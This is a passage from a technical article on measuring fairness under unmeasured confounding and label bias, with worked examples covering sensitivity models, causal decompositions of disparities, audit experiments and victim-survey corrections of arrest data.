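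Mansouri also works out which hidden outcomes to look up first. These are the ones that remain very uncertain and would most change the model's large errors. Looking up about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about losses above a fixed threshold, while choosing them at random removed 16%. But a model can have a narrow range and still not be useful. A model that gives every applicant a 50% chance of default cannot tell them apart, yet its squared error is 0.25 whether or not they default, so its tail loss is certain, and smaller than that of any fitted model in the test.

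Researchers can look up missing outcomes if they were recorded somewhere, as when a hospital finds that a patient was later treated elsewhere. A loan that was never made has no repayment history, so a lender that wants this information has to lend to some applicants it would normally refuse.

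## Unmeasured confounding in causal measures of fairness

A lender that wants to know why it approves fewer people from one racial group has to separate the effect of race from the effects of other differences between the groups. A factor missing from its records can distort the estimated effect of race, even when the records include every decision and outcome.

### How a hidden cause creates or conceals a direct effect

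Suppose the file records race (A), whether an applicant attended a selective college (M) and the lender's decision (Y). It does not record whether the applicant's parents are wealthy (U). M is a *mediator*, meaning a variable through which A may influence Y. The graph is

A → M ← U → Y,

possibly with another arrow from A to Y. Half of each group has wealthy parents. In group 1, 80% of applicants with wealthy parents and 40% of the others attended a selective college. In group 0, the shares are 60% and 20%. The lender approves 90% of applicants with wealthy parents, who can act as guarantors, and 30% of the rest, whatever their race or college.

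| | A = 1 | A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Selective college: share with wealthy parents | 67% | 75% |
| Selective college: share approved | 70% | 75% |
| Other college: share with wealthy parents | 25% | 33% |
| Other college: share approved | 45% | 50% |

Race has no effect on these decisions, but an analyst who compares applicants from the same kind of college finds a five-point advantage for group 0. Group 0 had a harder time getting into selective colleges, so its members who did get in are more likely to have wealthy parents.

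If the lender also discriminates, the same hidden factor can conceal that discrimination. Suppose the lender approves group 0 applicants less often by a fixed number of percentage points.

| Actual penalty for group 0 | Gap in overall approval rates | Apparent direct effect of race |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 points in favour of group 0 |
| 3 points | 3 points | 2 points in favour of group 0 |
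| 5 points | 5 points | None |
| 10 points | 10 points | 5 points against group 0 |

The overall gap is correct in every row because parental wealth is unrelated to race, but the explanation of the gap is wrong. The approval rate is 25 points higher for applicants from selective colleges, and the share of applicants who attended one is 20 points higher in group 1. The analyst therefore attributes 0.20 × 25 = 5 points of the gap to college, even though college has no effect.

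### The three parts of a disparity

Schemes for dividing a gap usually follow a decomposition that Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim published in 2018. Write Y(a, M(a′)) for the decision a person would get if the lender treated them as a member of group a, while their mediators were what they would have been in group a′. Y(0) is short for Y(0, M(0)). The gap P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) is the sum of

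- direct: P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y(0, M(1)) = 1 | A = 1),
- indirect: P(Y(0, M(1)) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 1),
- spurious: P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0).

Suppose the lender approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. It would have approved 52% of group 1 if it had treated them as members of group 0 and their mediators had stayed the same, and 45% if their mediators had also taken the values they would have had in group 0. Of the 20-point gap, 8 points are direct, 7 are indirect and 5 are spurious. The spurious part comes from causes that group membership shares with the decision, such as birthplace.

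Plečko and Bareinboim connect the direct part to *disparate treatment*, the legal term for using the protected attribute in a decision; *disparate impact*, where a neutral practice harms a group, can also involve the other two parts. They also prove that training a model to have no overall gap is almost never enough to make it fair by the causal measures. In the first row of the table above, an analyst would see no overall gap but report two false effects of five points each, in opposite directions.

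### Limiting hidden confounding with an odds ratio

Among applicants with identical files, suppose the lender approved 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. If nothing is hidden, being in group 1 would have raised group 0's approval rate by 20 points. The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, limits how wrong this could be. Let π(x) be the share of applicants with file x who belong to group 1, and π(x, u) the share among those who also have hidden factor u. The model assumes

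1/Γ ≤ [π(x)/(1 − π(x))] ÷ [π(x, u)/(1 − π(x, u))] ≤ Γ.

Learning u can therefore change the odds that an applicant belongs to group 1 by at most a factor of Γ. By Bayes's rule, among applicants with this file, no value of u can be more than Γ times as common in one group as in the other.

Applicants the lender would approve if they were in group 1 make up 60% of group 1, so if Γ = 2, they make up at least 60/2 = 30% of group 0. Applicants it would refuse if they were in group 1 make up the other 40% of group 1, so they make up at least 40/2 = 20% of group 0. The lender would therefore have approved between 30% and 80% of group 0's applicants if they had been in group 1. It actually approved 40%, so the direct effect is between −10 and +40 percentage points. The range first includes zero when 60/Γ = 40, so the breakdown value is 1.5.

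Paul Rosenbaum's 1987 model compares two people who have the same file, whereas Tan's compares one person with the average. Rosenbaum's model assumes that the two people's odds of belonging to group 1 differ by at most a factor of Γ. If one person's odds are 1.5 times the average and the other's are the average divided by 1.5, their odds differ by a factor of 2.25. The same records therefore have a breakdown value of 1.5 in Tan's model and 2.25 in Rosenbaum's, so a reported Γ is hard to interpret unless the analyst names the model.

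Small values of Γ can matter. In the college example, parental wealth corresponds to only 1.33 in Tan's model and 1.5 in Rosenbaum's. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) uses a general family of models that includes both. *Exact, Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies of Contingency Tables* (2025) proves that the search for the worst hidden factor can be limited to yes-or-no factors, though not under every sensitivity model.

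### Matching women with men, and Black-Hispanic with White suspects

Rosenbaum's model is usually applied to matched pairs. Suppose the lender's analyst pairs 1,000 applicants from group 0 with 1,000 from group 1 with the same files. At the approval rates above, only the group 1 member is approved in about 360 pairs, and only the group 0 member in about 160. If race had no effect, the chance that the approved member of such a pair belongs to group 1 would be at most Γ/(1 + Γ). The result stays statistically significant until Γ is about 1.9. With only 100 pairs and the same rates, it stops being significant at about 1.3, so this kind of breakdown value also depends on the number of pairs.

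Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019) were early to use this test for fairness, in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They defined *FACE* as the average effect of the protected attribute on everyone, and *FACT* as its average effect on the members of one group. To estimate FACE, they weighted each person by P(A = a)/P(A = a | X). A woman gets a weight of one half, for example, if 30% of all people are women but 60% of people with her features are. To estimate FACT, they matched members of the two groups. Exact matching found no pairs, so they mainly matched people by their estimated chance of belonging to the group FACT is measured on.

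| | Women compared with men, income above $50,000 | Black-Hispanic compared with White men, arrest after a police stop |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio, everyone (FACE) | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| Odds ratio, matched group (FACT) | 0.56 | 1.17, not significant |
| Γ up to which they call FACT robust | 4.5 | 3 |

The FACT figures come from full matching, which produced the best matches. The income result is strong, because a hidden factor would have to be much more closely related to sex than wealth was to race in the college example. But robustness up to a Γ of 3 is hard to interpret for the police stops, because the test finds the point at which a significant result stops being significant, and the police stop result was not significant. A hidden factor could also be concealing discrimination in the stops.

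Khademi and colleagues say that FACE and FACT give conflicting results for the police stops, and suggest that this is because the two measures average over different people. Sampling error is a simpler explanation, since the estimates on the logarithmic scale are 0.27 and 0.16, with standard errors of 0.13 and 0.17.

### Letting the noise terms be correlated

A counterfactually fair predictor should give a person the same prediction in either group. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, asked how far such a predictor could be from fair if its causal model omits a hidden cause. Their main example predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (G) and admission test score (L). Race influences both, and G influences L:

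G = f(A) + ε_G,  L = g(A, G) + ε_L.

This is an *additive-noise model*, because each variable is a function of its causes plus a noise term. A hidden cause of both G and L, such as good schooling, would make the two noise terms correlated. The procedure for two variables is as follows:

1. Fit both equations, assuming that the noise terms are independent.
2. Subtract the fitted values from each student's G and L, and train the predictor on what remains. If the assumption is right, these remainders do not depend on race.
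3. Choose a correlation p between the noise terms and fit the equations again.
4. Use the new equations to work out what each student's G and L would have been with a different race.
5. Run these values through the original equations and the predictor, and average the squared change in the predictions.
6. Repeat for other values of p.

An example shows a limit of this test. In this example, race raises G by 1, with G and L measured in units for which the noise left by the original fit has a standard deviation of 1.

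| Assumed correlation | Refitted equation for L | Direct effect of race | Effect through G | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5A + G | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.25A + 0.25G | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| −0.6 | −0.25A + 1.75G | −0.25 | 1.75 | 1.5 |

All three equations fit the records equally well. The direct effect more than doubles or changes sign, but the total effect stays the same. Counterfactual fairness depends only on the total effect, so a predictor trained on the remainders is fair at every correlation. This also holds for curved equations if they are flexible enough to absorb the correlation, because the original remainders are then fixed combinations of the new noise terms, and race affects neither.

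In theory, then, the law school test should find no unfairness, but Kilbertus and colleagues found some. The measured unfairness jumped as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. They suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the jump and that numerical instability caused the final rise. The slow rise may also come from fitting, since their method penalises large coefficients and the penalty affects each refitted model differently.

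The hidden cause does matter if the analyst disallows only some paths, an extension sketched in an appendix. Suppose race may influence the prediction through G but not directly through the test score, L, and the analyst removes a direct effect of 0.5 from the test score. If the true correlation is 0.6, a direct effect of 0.75 remains. If it is −0.6, the correction overshoots by 0.75.

With more variables, the largest change may not occur when every correlation is at its limit, because some combinations of correlations are impossible. For example, if one noise term is correlated with two others that are uncorrelated with each other, those two correlations cannot both exceed 0.71. The researchers therefore treat all the correlations as unknown, cap each at a chosen size, and use gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that increases unfairness.

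They applied this to a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, predicting health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. In both datasets, the fair predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one of which ignored race. However, they measured the fair predictor's unfairness by how much its predictions change with race, and the others' by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, so the results are not directly comparable.

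### Bounding each part of the disparity

*Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) bounds the direct, indirect and spurious parts separately. The bounds allow for hidden causes that link the protected attribute to the outcome, to a mediator or to the other covariates, but not for ones that link a mediator to the outcome or to another mediator. They therefore don't cover the college example, where parental wealth influenced both college and approval. This restriction is serious in studies of race or sex, because many things influence both a person's qualifications and a decision about them, while few things influence a person's sex.

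The method first rewrites each counterfactual in terms of simpler quantities. For instance, the approval rate that group 1 would have had as group 0 is

P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 1) = [P(Y(0) = 1) − P(Y = 1, A = 0)] / P(A = 1).

The records give everything on the right except P(Y(0) = 1), the approval rate if everyone belonged to group 0. That rate is a sum over covariates and mediators:

P(Y(0) = 1) = Σ P(Y = 1 | m, x, do(A = 0)) × P(m | x, do(A = 0)) × P(x),

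where do(A = 0) means setting everyone's group to 0. A general version of Tan's model then limits the first two factors, using one Γ for the outcome and another for the mediator.

If the decision-maker is a model, the first factor is the model's score, so only the Γ for the mediator remains. Suppose a model gives applicants a score of 0.7 if they have a good payment history and 0.3 if not, whatever their race. In group 1, 60% have a good history, compared with 40% in group 0, so the average scores are 0.54 and 0.46. With no hidden confounding, the whole gap of 0.08 is indirect. With Γ = 2, by the earlier arithmetic, between 20% and 70% of group 1 would have had good histories as members of group 0. The indirect part is then between −0.04 and 0.16, and the spurious part is the rest of the 0.08 gap.

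### Training against the worst case

The same paper trains a neural network to keep these worst cases small. Other networks first learn how common each group is at each value of the covariates, and how common each value of the mediator is in each group. The program then uses the predictor's output to compute the upper and lower limits of the three parts. If either limit of any part exceeds, in absolute value, a ceiling set by the user, the program adds a penalty to the training loss. It adjusts the predictor and the penalties and repeats the process.

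In a simulation with a hidden cause of both group membership and outcome, the direct effect of group membership on an ordinary network's predictions was between 0.06 and 0.14. The effect was between 0.05 and 0.06 for a network trained for fairness on the assumption that nothing was hidden, and between 0 and 0.01 for the worst-case network. These limits are averages over five runs. The second network's limits varied by about 0.05 between runs, so its disadvantage relative to the worst-case network is uncertain.

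Accuracy usually fell, sometimes by a lot. The table shows AUC for the recorded label.

| Simulation | Ordinary network | Fair, assuming nothing hidden | Fair in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause of group and outcome, level 1 | 0.858 | 0.811 | 0.678 |
| Level 2 | 0.825 | 0.789 | 0.762 |
| Level 3 | 0.804 | 0.800 | 0.523 |
| Level 4 | 0.754 | 0.747 | 0.575 |
| Hidden cause of group and mediator, levels 1–4 | 0.856–0.915 | 0.825–0.867 | 0.686–0.738 |
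| Several continuous features, level 1 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.705 |
| Several continuous features, levels 2–4 | 1.000 | 0.878–0.938 | 0.954–0.977 |

An AUC of 0.523 is barely better than guessing. Some of the loss comes from no longer reproducing discrimination, because group membership directly affected the recorded labels in these simulations. In the last row, the worst-case network did better than the other fair network, but the ceiling there was 0.5, compared with 0.02 in the first five rows.

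The levels are also a poor test of how the method performs under stronger confounding. In the published equations, a higher level raises the hidden factor's average but not its spread, and a factor that barely varies cannot confound much. In the first four rows, a one-standard-deviation change in the hidden factor alters the odds of belonging to group 1 by about 14% at every level.

Schröder and colleagues also predicted prison sentences of up to a year for drug offences, using a survey of US prisoners. An ordinary network tended to predict much longer sentences for non-White than for White prisoners, while the worst-case network, with Γ = 2, predicted similar sentences for both groups. The mean squared error rose from 3.24 to 4.96, so a typical error grew from about 1.8 to 2.2 months. Most of that increase came from requiring fairness at all, since raising Γ from 1 to 4 increased the error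 only slightly. Nobody knows the true effect of race on these sentences, so the example cannot show whether the worst-case predictions are fairer.

### What the methods assume, and what came later

| | Kilbertus and colleagues | Schröder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of fairness | Change in a person's prediction with a different group | Direct, indirect and spurious parts of a group gap |
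| What a hidden cause may link | Features with each other | The protected attribute with covariates, mediators or outcome |
| Form of the model | Functions plus normally distributed noise | No fixed form, but mediators take separate values |
| Sensitivity parameter | Correlation, from −1 to 1 | Odds ratio Γ, from 1 upwards |

Neither method bounds the false direct effect in the college example. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) cites several statistical tools for that case, which bound direct and indirect effects when a hidden factor influences both mediator and outcome. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses a single parameter between −1 and 1, as the correlated-noise approach does. Here the parameter measures the non-causal association between exposure and outcome.

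The study of COMPAS by Rho and colleagues, described earlier, lets hidden causes link the protected attribute, the mediators and the score as strongly as the data allow, and uses no sensitivity parameter. Men were 6 percentage points more likely than women to get a high score. The indirect part of that gap was between −2 and 17 points and the spurious part between −13 and 15, so either part could be positive or negative.

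Their results for age also depend on the causal measure used. If COMPAS had treated defendants over 30 as younger people with the same records, they would have been 3 to 45 percentage points more likely to get a high score, which suggests that being older lowers the score. But among defendants under 30 who faced a misdemeanour charge and had more than two prior offences, being over 30 would have raised the chance of a high score by 3 to 37 percentage points.

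Auditors have begun to report how sensitive their verdicts are to unmeasured confounding. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026), an audit declared a system non-compliant if a causal measure of harm exceeded 0.05. At a confounding strength of 1.5, the highest value tried, the lower end of the measure's 95% confidence interval was about 0.21. The verdict therefore has no breakdown value within the range examined. To rely on it, a reader has to know whether a hidden factor of strength 1.5 would be unusual.

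## Where plausible values for the distortion come from

Analysts usually have to judge the likely size of the bias directly to interpret a breakdown value, as *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes. Experiments, surveys and new reviews of old cases can inform that judgement, although each measures something slightly different from the distortion in the analyst's own records.

### What staged applications measure

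Bertrand and Mullainathan, whose résumé experiment Zhang and colleagues reanalysed, measured discrimination directly by sending staged applications with randomly assigned names. In a larger experiment of this kind, published in 2019, David Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button tested for age discrimination by sending 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Callback rates were 18% lower for applicants aged about 50, and 35% lower for those aged about 65, than for those aged about 30.

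If every callback to a younger applicant was deserved, these percentages equal α, the share of deserving applicants whom employers wrongly refused. If some were undeserved, α is smaller.

Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used this experiment to correct individual labels. They merged the two older groups, which leaves a callback rate of 18.7% for younger applicants (A = 1) and 14.0% for older ones (A = 0). Their method has four steps:

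1. Train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict callbacks from age group and the rest of the résumé.
2. Predict each applicant's chance of a callback twice, once as a younger person and once as an older one. The difference is the estimated effect of age on that applicant.
3. Change one younger applicant's callback to a refusal and one older applicant's refusal to a callback, choosing people for whom age seems to have been decisive.
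4. Repeat until the two groups have the same callback rate.

As printed, step 3 of the algorithm picks the older applicants with the smallest estimated effect, which is the opposite of the stated aim and may be a misprint.

Equal callback rates are a reasonable target here because the experimenters made the résumés comparable, whereas in an ordinary file one group might be better qualified. But, as in the earlier résumé experiment, the callbacks do not show what the shared rate should be. Changing labels in pairs takes about 408 changes in each group, or 2% of all labels, and implies an α of 10%. Adding callbacks only for older applicants would imply an α of 25%, and removing them only from younger applicants would imply an α of zero.

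Sariola and colleagues then tested a common remedy, which is to delete refused older applicants from the training data at random until the two age groups have the same callback rate. The table gives the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, in percentage points. A positive number means the model favours undeserving younger applicants over undeserving older ones.

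| Training data | Test labels | Original experiment | Discrimination doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Original | −3.1 | −3.8 |
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Corrected | 4.2 | 13.3 |
| Labels corrected | Corrected | 1.7 | 4.9 |

The common remedy seemed to overcorrect and favour older applicants when measured on the original labels, but it still favoured younger applicants when measured on the corrected labels. A neural network trained the same way had a gap of 9.5 points on the corrected labels. Training on corrected labels gave the smallest gap and lowered AUC by about one point.

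The size of these differences is less certain than their direction. Changing 408 labels in each group can move the gap by at most 5.5 points, but the reported move from −3.1 to 4.2 is 7.3 points, so something else must have differed between the two tests. The last row also reports a model's results on labels that the same method corrected, which favours that model. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of who deserved a callback.

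### Why an average effect does not show who was wronged

*Audits as Evidence* (2019) defines discrimination for a single application. An employer discriminates if it would have decided differently had the applicant's name signalled another race. Nobody can observe both decisions for the same application, so an experiment can measure only the average difference.

In the age experiment, that difference is about five percentage points. Perhaps 5% of the older applicants missed a callback because of their age, and nobody got one because of it. Or perhaps employers wanted entirely different people depending on age, in which case nearly 19% of the older applicants missed a callback they would have got if younger, and 14% got one only because they were older. Both possibilities fit the results, so if an employer refused an older applicant, the chance that the same applicant would have got a callback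 if younger is somewhere between 5% and 22%.

The rest of the résumé could narrow this range if it predicted callbacks well. The random forest trained on the original data had an AUC of only 0.576, so its estimates for individuals are probably very noisy. A corrected file may have about the right number of callbacks in each group but assign many of them to the wrong people.

Sending more applications to the same employer helps identify employers that discriminate. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) uses an experiment that sampled 125 entry-level vacancies at each large US company it studied. The researchers tried to send every vacancy four pairs of applications, each with one Black and one White applicant, for a total of up to 1,000 applications per company. If a company called back a quarter of them, the 95% confidence interval for its racial gap in callbacks would still extend about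 five percentage points either way, assuming the applications are independent. These experiments also measure only callbacks, so they provide little evidence about interviews, pay or promotion.

### Victim surveys and arrest records

Researchers can study whom the police arrest by asking crime victims what happened. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, combined a national survey of victims with police records of 3.3 million violent offences in 16 US states. They chose violent crimes because the victim usually sees the offender and can report the offender's race.

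They used 11,145 incidents from the survey to estimate how likely victims are to report a crime, given its type, the people involved, any injuries or weapons, and the setting. They then weighted each offence in the police records by one divided by that probability. An offence with a 50% chance of reaching the police counts as two, because for each one in the records there is probably another that nobody reported. Dividing arrests by the weighted total gives the arrest rate for all crimes. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for Black offenders and the second for White offenders, with standard errors in brackets.

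| Offence | Reported to police | Arrest, if reported | Arrest, all crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence | 21% (19), 19% (17) | 22%, 24% | 5% (20), 5% (19) |
| Robbery | 55% (6), 51% (7) | 17%, 33% | 9% (3), 17% (5) |
| Aggravated assault | 63% (4), 60% (4) | 40%, 56% | 25% (3), 34% (4) |
| Simple assault | 47% (5), 45% (4) | 38%, 50% | 18% (4), 22% (4) |

Overall, 17% of crimes by Black offenders and 21% of crimes by White offenders led to an arrest, with standard errors of 5 and 7 percentage points. Among crimes with similar characteristics, White offenders had 23% higher odds of arrest for robbery, and the other three offences showed no clear difference. The figures for sex offences are too imprecise to use.

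The earlier analysis of COMPAS tested what would follow if arrests missed an extra 23% of White reoffenders. These figures do not support a gap of that size and direction for violent crime, but they do not rule one out for COMPAS, because its label also covers other offences. For example, victim surveys cannot measure drug offences, and arrests for those may depend more on where the police patrol.

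The survey also counts crimes, while COMPAS counts people. If each offence carries an independent 21% chance of arrest, someone who commits one offence has a 79% chance of avoiding arrest, and someone who commits five has a 31% chance of avoiding arrest for all of them. Two groups with the same arrest rate per crime can therefore have different values of α if their offenders commit different numbers of crimes. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) points out that the police data contain no identifiers for offenders, so nobody can use them to count each person's offences.

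The method assumes that victims of similar crimes are equally likely to go to the police in both datasets. The mix of crimes differs, as the victim knew the offender in about 60% of aggravated assaults in the survey but 85% of those in the police records. Fogliato and colleagues adjust for this difference, but reporting may vary between neighbourhoods, and the survey has little information about location. They also leave out wrongful arrests.

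### From prior knowledge to a range of conclusions

A survey estimate comes with a margin of error, which should carry over into the conclusion. In a Bayesian measurement model, the analyst describes what they know about the distortion as a probability distribution, called a *prior*. The model combines the prior with the records to produce a distribution for the target.

Mikhaeil and colleagues did this for undiagnosed diabetes. Earlier research had estimated that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes had no diagnosis, compared with 16% of insured ones. Mikhaeil and colleagues used these figures to set the diagnosis thresholds in the measurement model described earlier, then predicted diabetes from diagnoses alone. They checked the predictions against blood sugar measurements in the same data. Ordinary regression underestimated the risk, especially for uninsured people, while the measurement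 model was well calibrated for both groups. The measurement model's accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 85.8% for ordinary regression and 86.1% for a model trained on true disease status.

Few analysts have such good outside evidence. The lender's file shows what happens when the prior is less certain. The lender approved 24% of group 0 and 36% of group 1, and the question is whether a smaller share of group 0 deserved loans. The table again assumes that the lender's only errors were wrongful refusals in group 0, and it ignores sampling error.

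| Prior for α | Target rate in group 0, median | 95% range | Probability that it is below 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% (95% range 4–16%) | 27% | 25–29% | Over 99% |
| About 25% (15–35%) | 32% | 28–37% | 95% |
| About 35% (25–45%) | 37% | 32–43% | 37% |
| Anything from 0% to 40%, equally likely | 30% | 24–39% | 83% |

A larger file would not bring these rows closer together, so the 95% in the second row comes almost entirely from the analyst's prior beliefs. An analyst who publishes only that row hides that a different, perhaps equally reasonable prior gives 37%.

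Some mistaken priors do more harm than others. Mikhaeil and colleagues simulated the arrest model described earlier, in which b is the change in criminal behaviour for each extra unit of policing and c is the effect of behaviour on arrests. A wrong prior for either made predictions less accurate. Getting b right mattered most for avoiding errors that varied with policing, because b determines how much of the difference between neighbourhoods the model attributes to behaviour. If the true b is 0.2 and the analyst is sure it is 0.4, the model will overestimate crime wherever policing is heavy. In a more complicated model, the analyst can find the parameters whose priors matter most by adjusting each prior slightly and seeing which conclusions change.

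### Comparing a hidden factor with a recorded one

Analysts who lack outside evidence often use their recorded covariates to judge how strong a hidden factor might be, a practice called *benchmarking*. They leave out one recorded covariate, repeat the analysis and see how much the result changes. They call a conclusion robust if overturning it would take a hidden factor much stronger than the strongest recorded one. Byun and colleagues used diabetes as a benchmark in their study of Paxlovid.

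*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) showed that a common version of this comparison can mislead even when the analyst's beliefs are correct. Cinelli and Hazlett's *The Risks of Informal Benchmarking* gives an example with a recorded cause X and a hidden cause U. A and Y are each the sum of X, U and independent noise, and these parts all have equal variance. A has no effect on Y, but regressing Y on A and X gives an estimated effect of 0.5, entirely because of U.

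If the analyst knows that U is exactly as strong as X, the obvious step is to assume that U has the same figures as those observed for X.

| | Share of variation in A explained | Share of variation in Y explained, given A | Effect of A after allowing for U |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's figures, copied for U | 1/3 | 1/10 | 0.31 |
| U's actual figures, once X is in the model | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |

Judging by the copied figures, a hidden factor like X could not explain the effect away, although U explains all of it. The figures are misleading for two reasons. First, X accounts for a third of all the variation in A. U accounts for the same amount, but this is half of what remains once X is in the model. Second, A is a common effect of X and U, so among people with the same A, those with a high X tend to have a low U. This makes X look less important for Y than it is. Cinelli and Hazlett's corrected bound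 takes both problems into account and gives the right answer, zero.

Huang, Beck and Antonelli (2024), in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing*, found the same problem with a measure of whether New York police treat Black people differently in mostly White neighbourhoods. No exact correction exists for their measure, so they used Cinelli and Hazlett's bounds to find how strongly a hidden factor could be related to race, place and the use of force. They then constructed an artificial factor with relations of that strength, tried every combination of directions for those relations, and kept the one that produced the most bias.

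Even a correct calculation depends on which covariates are chosen as benchmarks. If a lender's file contains only weak predictors of approval, an unrecorded factor twice as strong as any of them may not be unusually strong. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) recommends benchmarking mainly to researchers who already know a lot about which covariates matter. Like *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025), it warns that benchmarking cannot rule out hidden confounding.

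### Checking some of the labels

The most direct evidence comes from having independent reviewers decide some old cases again, preferably without knowing the applicant's group or the original decision. If the analyst picks the cases at random, the share of changed decisions estimates the original error rate, judged by the reviewers' standards.

When errors are rare, reviewers who check a random sample mostly confirm correct labels. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested a way to find likely errors first. The method estimates how a model's mistakes on test cases would change if one training record had slightly more weight. Records that would make the mistakes worse get high scores, and reviewers can check those first.

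Researchers trained a model to tell handwritten fours from nines after relabelling a random 20% of the nines as fours. With one cut-off, the scores flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. At those rates, about 96% of the flagged labels were wrong.

The method worked much less well on chest X-rays, where the researchers changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. Wrong labels still tended to score higher, but many correct ones also scored high. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training records had wrong labels. If a fifth of all records were wrong, ten records picked at random would include three or more wrong ones about a third of the time. The researchers suggest the task may have been too hard for the model, and that calculating the scores from only its last layer may have made them less reliable.

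Discrimination is probably harder to find than these artificial errors. The researchers flipped labels at random, but if a lender consistently refused one kind of applicant, a model can learn to predict those refusals, so they don't stand out as errors. The method also needs correct test labels to identify wrong predictions, so a lender would have to review some cases before using the scores. Because the flagged records are not a random sample, the share of errors among them would greatly overstate α.

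### A worked example

Suppose an employer interviewed 36% of its applicants aged about 30 and 24% of those aged about 65. An analyst wants to know whether a smaller share of the older applicants deserved an interview.

The analyst first assumes that the only errors were wrongful refusals of older applicants. The breakdown value of α is then one third, as it was for the lender with the same recorded rates. According to the age experiment, α could be as high as 35% for applicants of this age, just above the breakdown value, so on this evidence alone the conclusion is in doubt. The conclusion would be safer for applicants aged about 50 with the same recorded rates, because their α is at most 18% according to the experiment.

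The experiment covered other employers, so the analyst also has reviewers reconsider a random 200 of this employer's many refusals of older applicants, with all signs of age removed. The reviewers would have interviewed 16 of the 200 applicants, or 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 12%. Since the employer interviewed 24% of older applicants and refused the other 76%, the target rate is 24% + 0.76 × 8%, or about 30%.

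| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Recorded interview rates | 36% younger, 24% older |
| Breakdown value of α | 33% |
| α from the age experiment | At most 35% |
| α from the review | 20% (12–27%) |
| Target rate for older applicants, from the review | 30% (27–33%) |

The review puts α below the breakdown value, and I would give it more weight than the experiment because it concerns this employer's own decisions. But it checked for only one kind of error. If the target rate for older applicants is 33%, the top of the range, the conclusion fails if about one in twelve or more of the younger applicants' interviews were undeserved. The analyst can report that a smaller share of older than of younger applicants probably deserved an interview, provided that the employer rarely interviewed younger applicants who didn't deserve it. Reviewing a sample of the younger applicants' interviews would test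 this.
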